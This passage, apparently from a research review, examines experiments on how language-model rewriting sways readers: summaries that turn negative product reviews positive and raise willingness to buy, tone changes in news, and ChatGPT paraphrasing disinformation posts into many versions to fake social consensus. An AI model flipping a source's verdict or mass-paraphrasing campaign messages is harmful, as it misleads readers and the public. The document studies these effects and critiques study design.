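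Balanced articles with extreme sentiment seemed especially biased to readers. Khatiwada and colleagues connect this to the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against them. If the finding holds up, a summarizer that includes both sides but intensifies their language could seem less fair as a result. However, the finding depends on an interaction between tone and balance, and a study of this size can detect only a very large interaction.

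The models removed quotations from some articles, a change the researchers did not intend. Khatiwada and colleagues attribute this to how the models tend to rewrite text. Losing quotations may make an article seem less trustworthy, regardless of its tone. Trust rose modestly after readers learned that a model had changed the article, but they saw the original at the same time, which may have reassured them.

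### Reviews that turned positive

The largest effect comes from product reviews. The abstract of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* states that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. Seventy people took part. They said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading the original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

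The difference between 52.3% and 83.7% is 31.4 percentage points, or 32 if both figures are rounded first. The relative increase is 60%. The abstract's "32% more likely" therefore presents a percentage-point difference as a relative increase, which understates the relative effect.

The 32 points are the effect of reading a summary that gets the original review's verdict wrong, not of reading a model's summary in general. Alessa and colleagues added the experiment to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* after a peer reviewer objected that they had assumed, without testing it, that altered summaries would influence people. They explain in their reply that they used only reviews that a model had changed from neutral or negative to positive. Live Science describes the selection differently, as reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions.

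Such summaries were rare in the audit, at about 4% for the first four models. If each of them raised purchases by 31.4 points and no other summary had any effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. The overall effect could even be a decrease, because the most common change Alessa and colleagues found was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers.

The effect on the selected products is almost certainly real. Judging from the published test statistic, participants made about 690 decisions, roughly ten each. The test treats these decisions as independent, but they aren't, because some people are keener to buy than others. Even if each person's ten answers counted as one, though, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the positive summary.

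Unsurprisingly, people prefer products that appear to have good reviews. The result shows that participants relied on the summaries, but not what in the summaries persuaded them. A summary can make a bad review sound good by softening the complaints or leaving them out. It is also shorter than the review, and a short text may be more persuasive even if it is accurate. Adding a third group that read accurate summaries of the same reviews, matched for length, would separate the effect of the changed verdict from the effect of summarizing.

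The reviewer also asked how much alteration matters, for example whether a model that changed 10% of texts would be acceptable. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet answer this. Their experiment compares extreme changes with no change, so it gives little evidence about the effect of milder changes, such as a summary that calls a product "good" when the original review called it "excellent".

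### Many paraphrases of one message

A model's paraphrases can also influence readers without shifting the evaluation. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took messages that two American disinformation campaigns had repeatedly posted verbatim and had ChatGPT paraphrase them into many versions with the same meaning.

Repetition makes a claim more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. But ten identical posts look like the work of one organization, and rewording each post makes them look like the work of ten people who agree. The main result is the title of another abstract of this research, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*.

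A coder who compared any one of these paraphrases with the original message might correctly report no evaluative shift. The influence would come from the number and variety of messages, which a coder cannot see by comparing one paraphrase with the original.

### Separating words from facts

The experiments differ in how well they keep the facts constant and in what they ask of readers.

| Experiment | What differed between versions | Were the facts the same? | What readers reported |
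|---|---|---|---|
| Feroz and Kunst, Study 1 | a few words | mostly | perceived bias, trust, openness |
| Feroz and Kunst, Study 2 | sentence structure, attribution and style | less often | perceived bias, trust, openness |
| Shu and colleagues | the whole account | accurate, but the selection could differ | political opinions |
| Khatiwada and colleagues | tone and balance | not always, since some quotations disappeared | emotions, perceived bias, trust |
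| Alessa and colleagues | an original review or a summary with a different verdict | no | willingness to buy |
| Dash and colleagues | identical or varied wording of repeated messages | yes, by design | belief, perceived agreement |

Only Study 1 comes close to isolating the choice of evaluative words within a single text, and it is the one that found no effect. This does not show that effects come only from changes in content, because Study 1 had the weakest edits and the Mrs. Smith experiments found that grammar can affect blame. The studies also measured different outcomes. A word might change what readers think of a minister without changing how much they trust the newspaper, and Feroz and Kunst asked only about the headlines.

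Researchers could separate words from facts by crossing them. Take GPT-4o's account of the Seattle strike and Wikipedia's. A careful editor would first prepare two more texts, one with Wikipedia's facts in GPT-4o's style and one with GPT-4o's facts in Wikipedia's style. Each participant would then read one of the four:

- Wikipedia's facts in Wikipedia's wording
- Wikipedia's facts in GPT-4o's wording
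- GPT-4o's facts in Wikipedia's wording
- GPT-4o's facts in GPT-4o's wording

The average difference between the two wordings would give the effect of word choice, and that between the two sets of facts the effect of selection. Coders would have to check that the editor had not changed the facts. A fifth group that read nothing would show which of the original accounts had changed readers' opinions.

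Such an experiment would need many readers. If the d of 0.14 in Shu and colleagues' study came half from wording and half from selection, each would contribute 0.07, and detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take about 3,200 readers for each wording. Both comparisons could use the same readers, so the four texts would need about 6,400 in total, more than three times as many as Shu and colleagues had.
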